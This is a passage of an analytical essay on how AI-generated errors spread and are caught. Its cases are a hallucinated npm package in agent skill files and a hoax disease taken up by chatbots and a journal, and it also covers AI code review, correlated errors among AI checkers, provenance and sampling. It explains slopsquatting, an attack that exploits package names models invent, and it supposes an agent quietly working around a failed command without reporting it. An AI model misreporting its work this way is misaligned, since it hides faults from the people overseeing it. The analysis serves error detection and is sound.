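Other results are more encouraging. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. Shao and colleagues told newer models which reports shared a source, how reliable the reports were and how correlated their errors were. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost exactly the right probability. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse, because they then discarded real evidence. The same instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were exact copies, which suggests that it had been counting the copies more than once. On the open web, though, a model has to work out which pages share a source.

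Copying was common long before chatbots. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 19 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most were agency stories, syndicated columns or articles shared between papers with the same owner. A reader who opened two copies could often see that the text was the same. The researchers' software matched 92 percent of reprints to the original, even after the researchers had cut and edited the text. When they had three AI models rewrite 200 articles each, the software matched none of the rewrites to the originals.

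A test that ignores wording and looks for new names worked better. A reporter who covers an event independently will usually mention people and places that the earlier article didn't, while a rewrite adds few. The test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. But it detected only 17 percent of real news articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one, so two pages can be classified as independent and still share a mistake.

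## Two errors traced from origin to discovery

Two errors outside the laboratory are documented well enough to trace from start to finish. One is react-codeshift, a software package invented by an AI model. Its name spread to 237 code repositories in three months. The other is bixonimania, a disease that researchers invented as a test. Chatbots described it as real, and a medical journal article cited it. Anyone who opened the right page could have seen that something was wrong, but both errors lasted until somebody outside the chain went looking.

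### A package that nobody had written

JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public package registry. Typing "npx" and a package's name downloads and runs whatever code the name's owner has published there, or fails if nobody has registered the name. An attacker can therefore register names that AI models tend to invent and wait for someone to request one. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

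On October 17, 2025, a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub gained 47 "skills," which are text files of instructions that an AI agent loads before a task. Charlie Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model wrote them with no apparent human review. At least two of them told agents to update old web code with react-codeshift, a tool that didn't exist. Eriksen thinks the model blended the names of two similar tools that did exist, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

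The command would have looked correct at a glance. It pointed to a file called rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js. The real react-codemod has a file with that name, and a later version of the skill links to it, according to Snyk's security audit *react-modernization* (2026). The wording also resembles the commands on npm's page for *react-codemod*. A programmer who had used either tool would have recognized nearly everything in the line. Searching npm for the package would have taken a few seconds and found nothing.

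### 237 copies

Most of the copies were forks, which duplicate a whole repository with one click, so the people who made them may never have opened the file. About 100 forks kept it in the same folder, and one user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories.

A few copies included changes to the text. One was a Japanese version, and another replaced "npx" with "bunx," a different command that does the same job. Whoever made that replacement, whether a person or a model, edited the word next to the false name but left the name unchanged. Neither change required knowing whether the package existed.

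Running the command was a better check than reading it, because any attempt to run it before January 2026 would have failed. Nobody knows how many such failures there were, since npm keeps no download count for a package that doesn't exist. An agent that hit the error could have switched to jscodeshift and finished the task without reporting it, like the analyst who corrected her own slide but left her colleague's copy wrong.

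The count of 237 may be too low. An automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), found metadata listing 2,347 forks, about ten times as many. But forks made before October wouldn't have contained the file unless their owners updated them, and the audit flagged the number as possibly false.

### The search that found it

Eriksen works for Aikido, a company that sells security tools. In July 2025 he started collecting npx commands from the documentation of npm packages and checking whether the packages they named existed. Many didn't. He put the project aside until December, then extended the search to GitHub, where he found react-codeshift in more than 200 repositories. He traced them all to the October upload. On January 14, 2026, 89 days after that upload, he registered the name so that nobody else could.

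His search was designed verification, although nobody who wrote, copied or used the skills had asked for it. The July results also make it harder to blame agents, because ordinary documentation, which people were supposed to read, already named many packages that nobody had published. Models may have written some of that documentation, but human readers had evidently not corrected it.

After Eriksen registered the package, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Automatic mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package, and Eriksen says they usually account for 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards. He attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the skill.

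That is a reasonable inference, but the counts don't identify who downloaded anything. A person who pasted in the command would look the same, as would another researcher curious about the name. Five days is also a short time, and he gives no data for the comparison packages. His employer benefits if companies worry about this kind of attack. Still, he says clearly that nobody was harmed and that no major project had copied the file.

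Somebody corrected the skill, and the versions that Snyk audited in February and March both called jscodeshift. Forks don't update automatically when the original changes, so a copy gets the correction only if its owner fetches it. Registering the name protected every copy from attackers at once, but an agent following an uncorrected copy would still get a placeholder that can't update any code.

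### A disease with jokes in the small print

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she needed a fake condition, a fake university and a fake scientist. Her team called the condition bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They named the fake lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "lying loser."

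In early 2024 the team published two blog posts about the condition. It then put two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts research that hasn't been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on April 26, eleven days after submission, and *Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on May 6, two days after submission. The table shows where a reader could have noticed the hoax.

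| Part of the paper | April preprint | May preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Nothing odd except the disease | A trial "with an r-BS design" |
| Abstract | "Blue light" at 500–700 nanometers, which is green to red | The same, plus skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI |
| Methods | "Fictional individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Results | "This entire paper is made up" | More "made-up individuals" |
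| Funding and thanks | The Sideshow Bob Foundation; a laboratory on the USS Enterprise | The Sideshow Bob Foundation; the University of Fellowship of the Ring |

Anyone who read either paper to the end would almost certainly have noticed the joke. It was much harder to spot in the abstracts, because the clues there require some knowledge of optics or dermatology.

Retellings have made the hoax sound easier to spot than it was. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström mixes up the two papers and remembers the title as something like "A Real BS Design." The sentence "This entire paper is made up" appears only in the April preprint, but the journal article cited the May one. A dermatologist skimming the May preprint's title could have taken "r-BS" for a technical abbreviation.

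### How the chatbots used it

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*. Perplexity estimated that it affected one person in 90,000, a figure the hoaxers had invented for the abstract of the April preprint.

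Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes these answers to training data from a large public archive of web pages. But the first preprint went up only four days before the end of April, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. The earliest answers more likely came from retrieval, and at least some probably relied on the blog posts.

Some of the questions already contained the word "bixonimania," so the answers to them are a weak test. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient would therefore have heard of several likelier conditions first, but would have had no reason to doubt bixonimania without opening the preprint.

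No patient is known to have been harmed. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the effect "a clear harm" but doesn't identify anyone who was harmed. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated.

### How it got into a journal

In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in it describes bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and adds that research on the mechanism is underway. The claim fit the study's own data, in which patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens. As with the wrong Boeing figure, the error agreed with what the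 reader already expected.

The reference accurately gave the preprint's title, supposed authors and link, so a program that checks whether references exist would have passed it. A program that compared the sentence with the preprint's abstract might also have passed it, since the abstract describes the condition as "recently identified," links it to blue light and recommends more research on the mechanism. The clearest mismatch was in color, since the article defines dark circles as brown or dark brown and the preprint describes pink eyelids.

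Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the hoax hadn't read it, which is very likely true of the full text. Osmanovic Thunström connects the citation to researchers' growing reliance on AI. She may be right, but someone who found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract could have written the same sentence. Nobody has published evidence of how Banchhor and colleagues found it.

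This part of the chain is also poor evidence that AI removes human readers. The article had three authors and went through peer review, and one click on the fourth reference would have led to the made-up individuals. Apparently nobody with a reason to open the preprint read far enough to object.

Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots treated the disease as more credible once a peer-reviewed article mentioned it. She doesn't give a before-and-after comparison, but her claim is plausible, because an AI system could now cite a medical journal as well as the preprints, even though the journal had added no evidence.

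*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it, after *Nature* asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives "three irrelevant references" as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, but doesn't identify the other two. It also states that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* published its story on April 7. Three days later, Preprints.org marked the May paper, by the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), as *Withdrawn*, after it had been online for almost two years. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the story came out.

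### What it took to expose them

Eriksen and *Nature* both checked the original source rather than judging the copies. Eriksen checked whether the package existed in the registry, a yes-or-no check that a program could run on every command in every skill. Catching the bixonimania error required someone to read past an abstract, because the document existed and supported most of what the article said about it.

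An honest mistake could last much longer than the sixteen months that passed between publication and retraction of the false disease. Osmanovic Thunström's team knew from the beginning that the disease was fake and could have exposed it at any time. The author of an honest mistake wouldn't know there was anything to correct, and the text would lack obvious clues such as an acknowledgement thanking someone on the USS Enterprise.

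The name react-codeshift stood out to Eriksen because the same command appeared in 237 repositories. If the skill had stayed in a single repository, he might have scrolled past it or chosen a more common name to investigate. But the repetition could also have reassured a programmer who wondered whether react-codeshift was real.

### The errors that nobody found

Errors that people discover are therefore unlikely to be typical. Suppose there are 1,000 invented package names, of which 990 appear in three repositories each and ten appear in 200 each. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of leading somebody to the error, people will find about 29 of the rare names and nine of the common ones. The names they find will average 48 copies, compared with five for all 1,000. More than 960 will remain undiscovered, and a list of known cases will make such errors look rarer and more widely copied than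 they are.

Absurdity has a similar effect. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. It resembled a 2015 April Fools' joke about "Tin Man Syndrome," and research sleuths had suspected that its images came from the joke, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. The journal also retracted five other papers with shared authors, including reports on a drug reaction in a teenager, a complication of heart surgery and a severe headache (Retraction Watch, 2025). None of those subjects is absurd, and the papers might not have been retracted without their connection to the heart report. There is no sign that AI was involved in this case, but dull AI errors presumably escape attention in the same way.

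A systematic search can find errors that anecdotes don't reveal. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in open-access medical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were suspect. Many of the flagged references had an identifier that linked to an unrelated article, so clicking on it would have exposed the problem. The audit would have missed bixonimania because it looked only for references to papers that don't exist.

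How long an error lasted is also known only after somebody finds it. Eriksen noticed react-codeshift after about two months, but an error from the same week that is still in use has already lasted much longer and isn't counted in any average. Adding more famous cases wouldn't solve this. A researcher would have to choose a set of errors before anyone knew which would be found, and follow all of them.

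Successful checks are missing from the record as well. If a programmer deleted the react-codeshift line because the command failed, or a reviewer told an author to remove bixonimania, the error stopped there and nobody wrote an article about it. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors cited bixonimania and that reviewers caught them, though she adds that "we cannot know." If she is right, people checked sources more often than the one published citation suggests.

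## Whether deliberate checks can replace the lost ones

Deliberate checks can replace many of the lost ones when there is something fixed to compare a claim with, such as a source document, a package registry or the rules of logic. Software can make far more of these comparisons than readers ever did. It is much worse at catching errors that nobody told it to look for, and AI checkers tend to accept some of the same false claims as the AI systems they check.

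### The case for replacement

Readers probably caught few errors in the first place. In the earlier model, a false claim with 500 readers had only a 14 percent chance of being reported, even when 60 percent of them opened the source. A program that examined every claim and caught only one error in six would do better. For a claim with 10,000 readers, though, the program would have to catch 95 percent of errors to match the readers. Deliberate checks should therefore replace readers most easily where readers checked least, on obscure pages and in notes that pass between agents.

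Checking with software also takes much less human time. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues had a model compare 98,020 claims with the cited pages. A person who spent one minute on each claim would have needed more than 1,600 hours, or about 41 working weeks.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics is the best example so far of deliberate checking. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked.

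Lean checks the whole argument, which is better than what most readers did. A mathematician who opens a long paper to borrow one result may look closely at only one page. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof checker will catch a wrong sign if the formal proof covers that step.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the abstract, because Lean can confirm only that the code proves the formal theorem. If the abstract states a result for all networks and the code covers only finite ones, the proof will pass even though the abstract is wrong. But comparing a few definitions with an abstract is much easier than checking 80 pages of argument. The other 55 percent of the manuscripts, nearly 400, had no such code, so they need either readers or a formal proof.

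Few claims outside mathematics can be checked this way. Nobody can derive Boeing's 2022 costs from axioms, so a program has to find them in a document and interpret the column headings.

### Twice as much code and thinner review

Software companies have already moved much of their checking from people to programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had doubled, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-written.

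The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Quality didn't visibly decline. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

That result is encouraging, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault. If people look at less code, they may notice fewer faults, and the revert rate could stay flat while faults accumulate. For example, a program that takes Boeing's costs from the wrong column will run without crashing, so nobody has an obvious reason to revert it. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found no sign of a rise in the two weeks after an AI-written change, though they had no data on which files each change touched. They acknowledge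 that their measures do not capture defects, service incidents or hard-to-maintain code.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks. After the company set its target, AI-labeled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The figure doesn't measure how often people later undid AI-written changes.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of changes that went through with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The number of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment also rose, by about two thirds. People were reviewing more than before but still falling behind, and much of the extra work consisted of approvals without comment.

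The company isn't unusual in this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had for all code in early 2024, and 46 percent as many for changes with no detectable AI use. Some of the changes in the second group probably involved undetected AI use, but reviewers may also have had less time for everyone's code.

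Code review is a deliberate check, so a company can see when its review rate falls. The unplanned checks that happen during a review are harder to count. A reviewer asked to approve one function may notice a bug in the function above it, but an approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read either function.

### Comparing claims with their sources

For ordinary text, a program can split an answer into claims, fetch the cited documents, find the relevant passages and decide whether they support each claim. It can then block the answer, flag the doubtful parts or let everything through. According to Xu and colleagues, Google intends every claim in an AI Overview to be traceable to a specific page, so this kind of check tests AI Overviews against Google's own standard.

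Published results differ widely. The audit found that cited pages failed to support 11 percent of claims in AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, which found that 50 to 90 percent of statements lacked full support from their sources. The systems and questions differed, and requiring full support is a stricter test than the audit's, so the figures don't measure how much AI answers improved in a year.

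The comparison works best when the program has a precise reference to check against, as Singh and Pawar's gates did. A company checking a new report has only the source documents, so its program must also confirm the year, unit and definition of each figure. The software that Guan and colleagues built does this, but someone has to handle the cases where it abstains.

A check against the source also can't find an error in the source itself, such as the invented disease in the bixonimania preprints.

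### Records that travel with a claim

A provenance record makes the comparison easier by linking each claim to its source. In the Boeing example, the first agent would pass on the figure with the name of the document, the row ("Total costs and expenses") and the column (2023). The second agent would add the formula for the margin, and the third would attach all of this to its sentence about Boeing spending more than it earned. A person who doubted the sentence could trace it back to the column heading in three steps. A program could detect that a claim about 2022 uses a figure from 2023.

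Bandara and colleagues propose a version of this for the whole web. Pages written for AI agents would carry a cryptographic chain of records and be marked with one of four levels of human supervision. In such a chain, each party typically signs its record together with a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone can detect later tampering.

A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is right. If the first agent enters "2022" for a figure from the 2023 column, every later agent will receive the wrong year with a valid signature. The supervision level has a similar weakness, because a publisher could honestly state that a person had approved a page even if that person never opened its sources.

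Provenance records could also resolve some apparent errors. Xu and colleagues cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia study for a fall in traffic of about 15 percent, but the version described earlier attributes a fall of only about 5 percent to AI Overviews. The larger figure may come from an earlier version of the study. A record of the version cited would show whether the citation was wrong or just out of date.

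Some evidence suggests that people and models can use such records. In the small user study described earlier, people who cross-checked an agent's work against a log of its steps tended to make better judgments. A note about shared sources stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting copied false claims, but it didn't help two smaller models. A provenance record therefore helps only if the next reader, human or AI, takes it into account.

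### Labels that tell readers when to check

Another approach is to label answers by how reliable they are, so that readers check the doubtful ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such labels on 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of these, or nothing.

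The labels had a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled "high confidence" at 3.77 on average and those labeled "low confidence" at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The two effects seemed to be independent, so a wrong answer labeled "high confidence" would have scored about the same as a right answer labeled "low confidence".

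The researchers assigned the labels without regard to whether the answer was right. This isolated the effect of a label, but the experiment can't show how much an accurate label would help. It also didn't measure whether people checked answers. Some of the low-confidence answers told people to double-check with another source, but participants only rated a screenshot. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer detectably affected their trust in the chatbot.

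A confidence label could even discourage checking. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what "85 percent confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads the label this way will check less, and will be badly misled if a wrong answer is labeled with high confidence.

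In a separate survey of 1,000 users, looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common. Labels may therefore be more useful if they direct people to a particular sentence and source. One interviewee suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer and asking readers to fact-check them.

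### A check finds what it was told to find

The programs described so far test for particular kinds of error, and their designers have to decide what counts as an error. Singh and Pawar's gates, for example, ignored differences of up to 2 percent so that rounding $71.2 billion to $71 billion wouldn't be flagged. That is reasonable, but a false figure within 2 percent of the true one would always pass. In about 3 percent of cases, the researchers' software couldn't find a planted number even in the text where they had just planted it, because the number was written as "71200" in their log and "$71.2B" in the text.

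A designer can fix such problems after discovering them, but problems that nobody has thought of are harder. Checking that every package in an agent's instructions exists would have caught react-codeshift immediately, but that check became obvious only after people learned that AI models invent package names. An analyst reading Boeing's results might notice that the company had changed its accounting method, or that the document was a draft, without having listed these possibilities beforehand.

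This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate, because people who could notice any kind of error usually notice very little. The students who admired the bullet points on the College's page are an example. Unplanned reading may be most valuable for suggesting planned checks. When someone finds a new kind of error by accident, a programmer can write a test that looks for it everywhere. If nobody reads the intermediate text, the tests will still find known kinds of error but may be slow to cover new ones.

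An open-ended instruction to an AI checker, such as "look for anything wrong," partly avoids the problem because the checker can point out errors that its user never mentioned. But this brings back the possibility that the checker will share the writer's mistakes.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

AI models often agree on wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. For 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

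Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, people will tend to choose it too, so some agreement above chance is expected. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A better checker may therefore share more of a good writer's remaining mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

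Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that one model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims, another accepts a share *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The left-hand term is the overlap expected by chance, and the right-hand term is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The table applies the formula to a first model that accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second that accepts 5 percent.

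| Correlation | False claims that both accept | First model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% |

The two middle correlations come from their experiments with 15 models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model treated a claim as true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Using a checker from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but in this example it catches only seven more errors in every hundred.

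The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4 percent against 8.9. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related. The models all judged a fixed list of claims, but Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

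Adding more AI checkers doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula given earlier for sources that copy each other, nine such judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

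Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

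Conventional software mostly avoids repeating an AI model's mistakes. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof even if an AI model would accept it, and a search of npm's registry shows whether a package exists there. Where such a check exists, it complements an AI writer better than a second AI model does. It can still fail if a model chooses what to look up and, for instance, picks the wrong year.

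### Judging whether research is worth doing

Some incidental checks involve judgment more than facts. A scientist who opens a paper to borrow its method may decide that the research question was badly chosen. That opinion can't be checked against a document, so researchers test AI models' judgment by whether it agrees with that of experts.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher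 would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing. It scored higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues nevertheless think that future models could match human researchers.

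The test may also understate what both the researchers and the AI model can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the model couldn't search the web. The answers counted as correct are also only what some researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

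Human judgment wasn't very consistent either. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences they felt strongly about after discussion, and to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only the large differences in score. Someone who reads a proposal in passing doesn't discuss it with other reviewers, so one reader's impression that a project isn't worthwhile was probably never a reliable check. A planned review that makes people discuss their disagreements could be better than the incidental checks it replaces.

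### Reading a sample

Where neither conventional software nor AI is good enough, an organization can have people read some of the outputs. Suppose that agents produce 10,000 reports and 1 percent of them, or 100, contain a serious error. If a person reads 100 reports chosen at random and recognizes every error, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent

On average she will find one error and leave the other 99 in place. If she recognizes only half of the errors she reads, her chance of finding at least one falls to 39 percent. Even a reader who recognizes every error would need to read about 300 reports to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

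Finding no errors in a sample is only mildly reassuring. If all 100 sampled reports are correct, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, which would mean 300 bad reports out of 10,000.

A sample is more useful for finding causes than for removing errors one at a time. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from the same fault, such as an agent that always takes figures from the first column. A reader of 100 reports has a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 60 errors. If she recognizes the fault, a programmer can search for it in the other reports and correct all of them. One suspicious package name similarly led Eriksen to more than 200 repositories.

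People can also read the outputs that a program has flagged. Suppose the program catches 80 of the 100 bad reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 good ones. A person would have 575 reports to read, and 80 of them would be bad. Reading 575 reports at random would turn up about six bad ones. But most of the flags are false alarms, and a reader who sees six good reports for every bad one may start approving them without much thought.

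She should still read some of the reports that the program didn't flag, because the program can't detect the 20 remaining errors. A random sample of 100 would have only a 19 percent chance of including any of them. As the program improves, people have to read more reports to find out what it misses.

Unlike incidental reading, sampling gives an obscure report the same chance of attention as a popular one, and somebody is responsible for recording the results. But it works only if the reader has the time and skill to check reports against their sources. An employee who must read 100 reports in a day can check only whether they sound right, which wouldn't have exposed the wrong Boeing figure.

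### Bringing readers back to the source

Search engines could also try to restore some of the lost visits. In the experiments described earlier, the only change shown to do this was removing the AI Overview altogether, and nobody measured whether the extra visits exposed more errors.

Clearer links are a milder remedy. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it inside the answer, such as with a dropdown. Their own interviewees preferred dropdowns to pop-up windows and liked to see the passage that supported a claim. An excerpt saves the reader from opening the source and would often show when the source doesn't support the claim. But a model or a program has to choose the excerpt. If it showed the analyst the row with $70.1 billion but left out the column headings, she would be more confident in the wrong figure.

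More prominent sources may also increase trust among people who never open them. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, links made people more confident in their answers, but only those who checked the sources became better at telling when to rely on the AI. A company could therefore add links and see satisfaction rise without any increase in checking.

Regulators have focused mainly on how the problem affects publishers. Xu and colleagues report that by October 2026 the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had both targeted AI Overviews directly, and they link this scrutiny to publishers' loss of visitors and advertising income. At least half of the pages cited in Overviews carried display advertising, so a publisher usually loses money when a reader doesn't click through.

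A remedy for publishers' lost income might do little to restore checking by readers. If Google paid publishers for using their pages, the publishers could afford to keep correcting those pages, but readers would have no more reason to open them. Giving publishers the right to keep their pages out of AI Overviews would bring readers back only on searches where the Overview then disappeared. On other searches, Google could write the answer from other pages, and readers might not notice the difference.

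Rules about how Google displays its sources could affect checking more directly. Nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in Overviews didn't appear in the ordinary results on the same first page, so a reader who skips the Overview's own links may never see them. Regulators could require Google to show the supporting passage next to each claim. They could then use some deliberately wrong answers to test whether people catch more errors, since click counts alone wouldn't show that.
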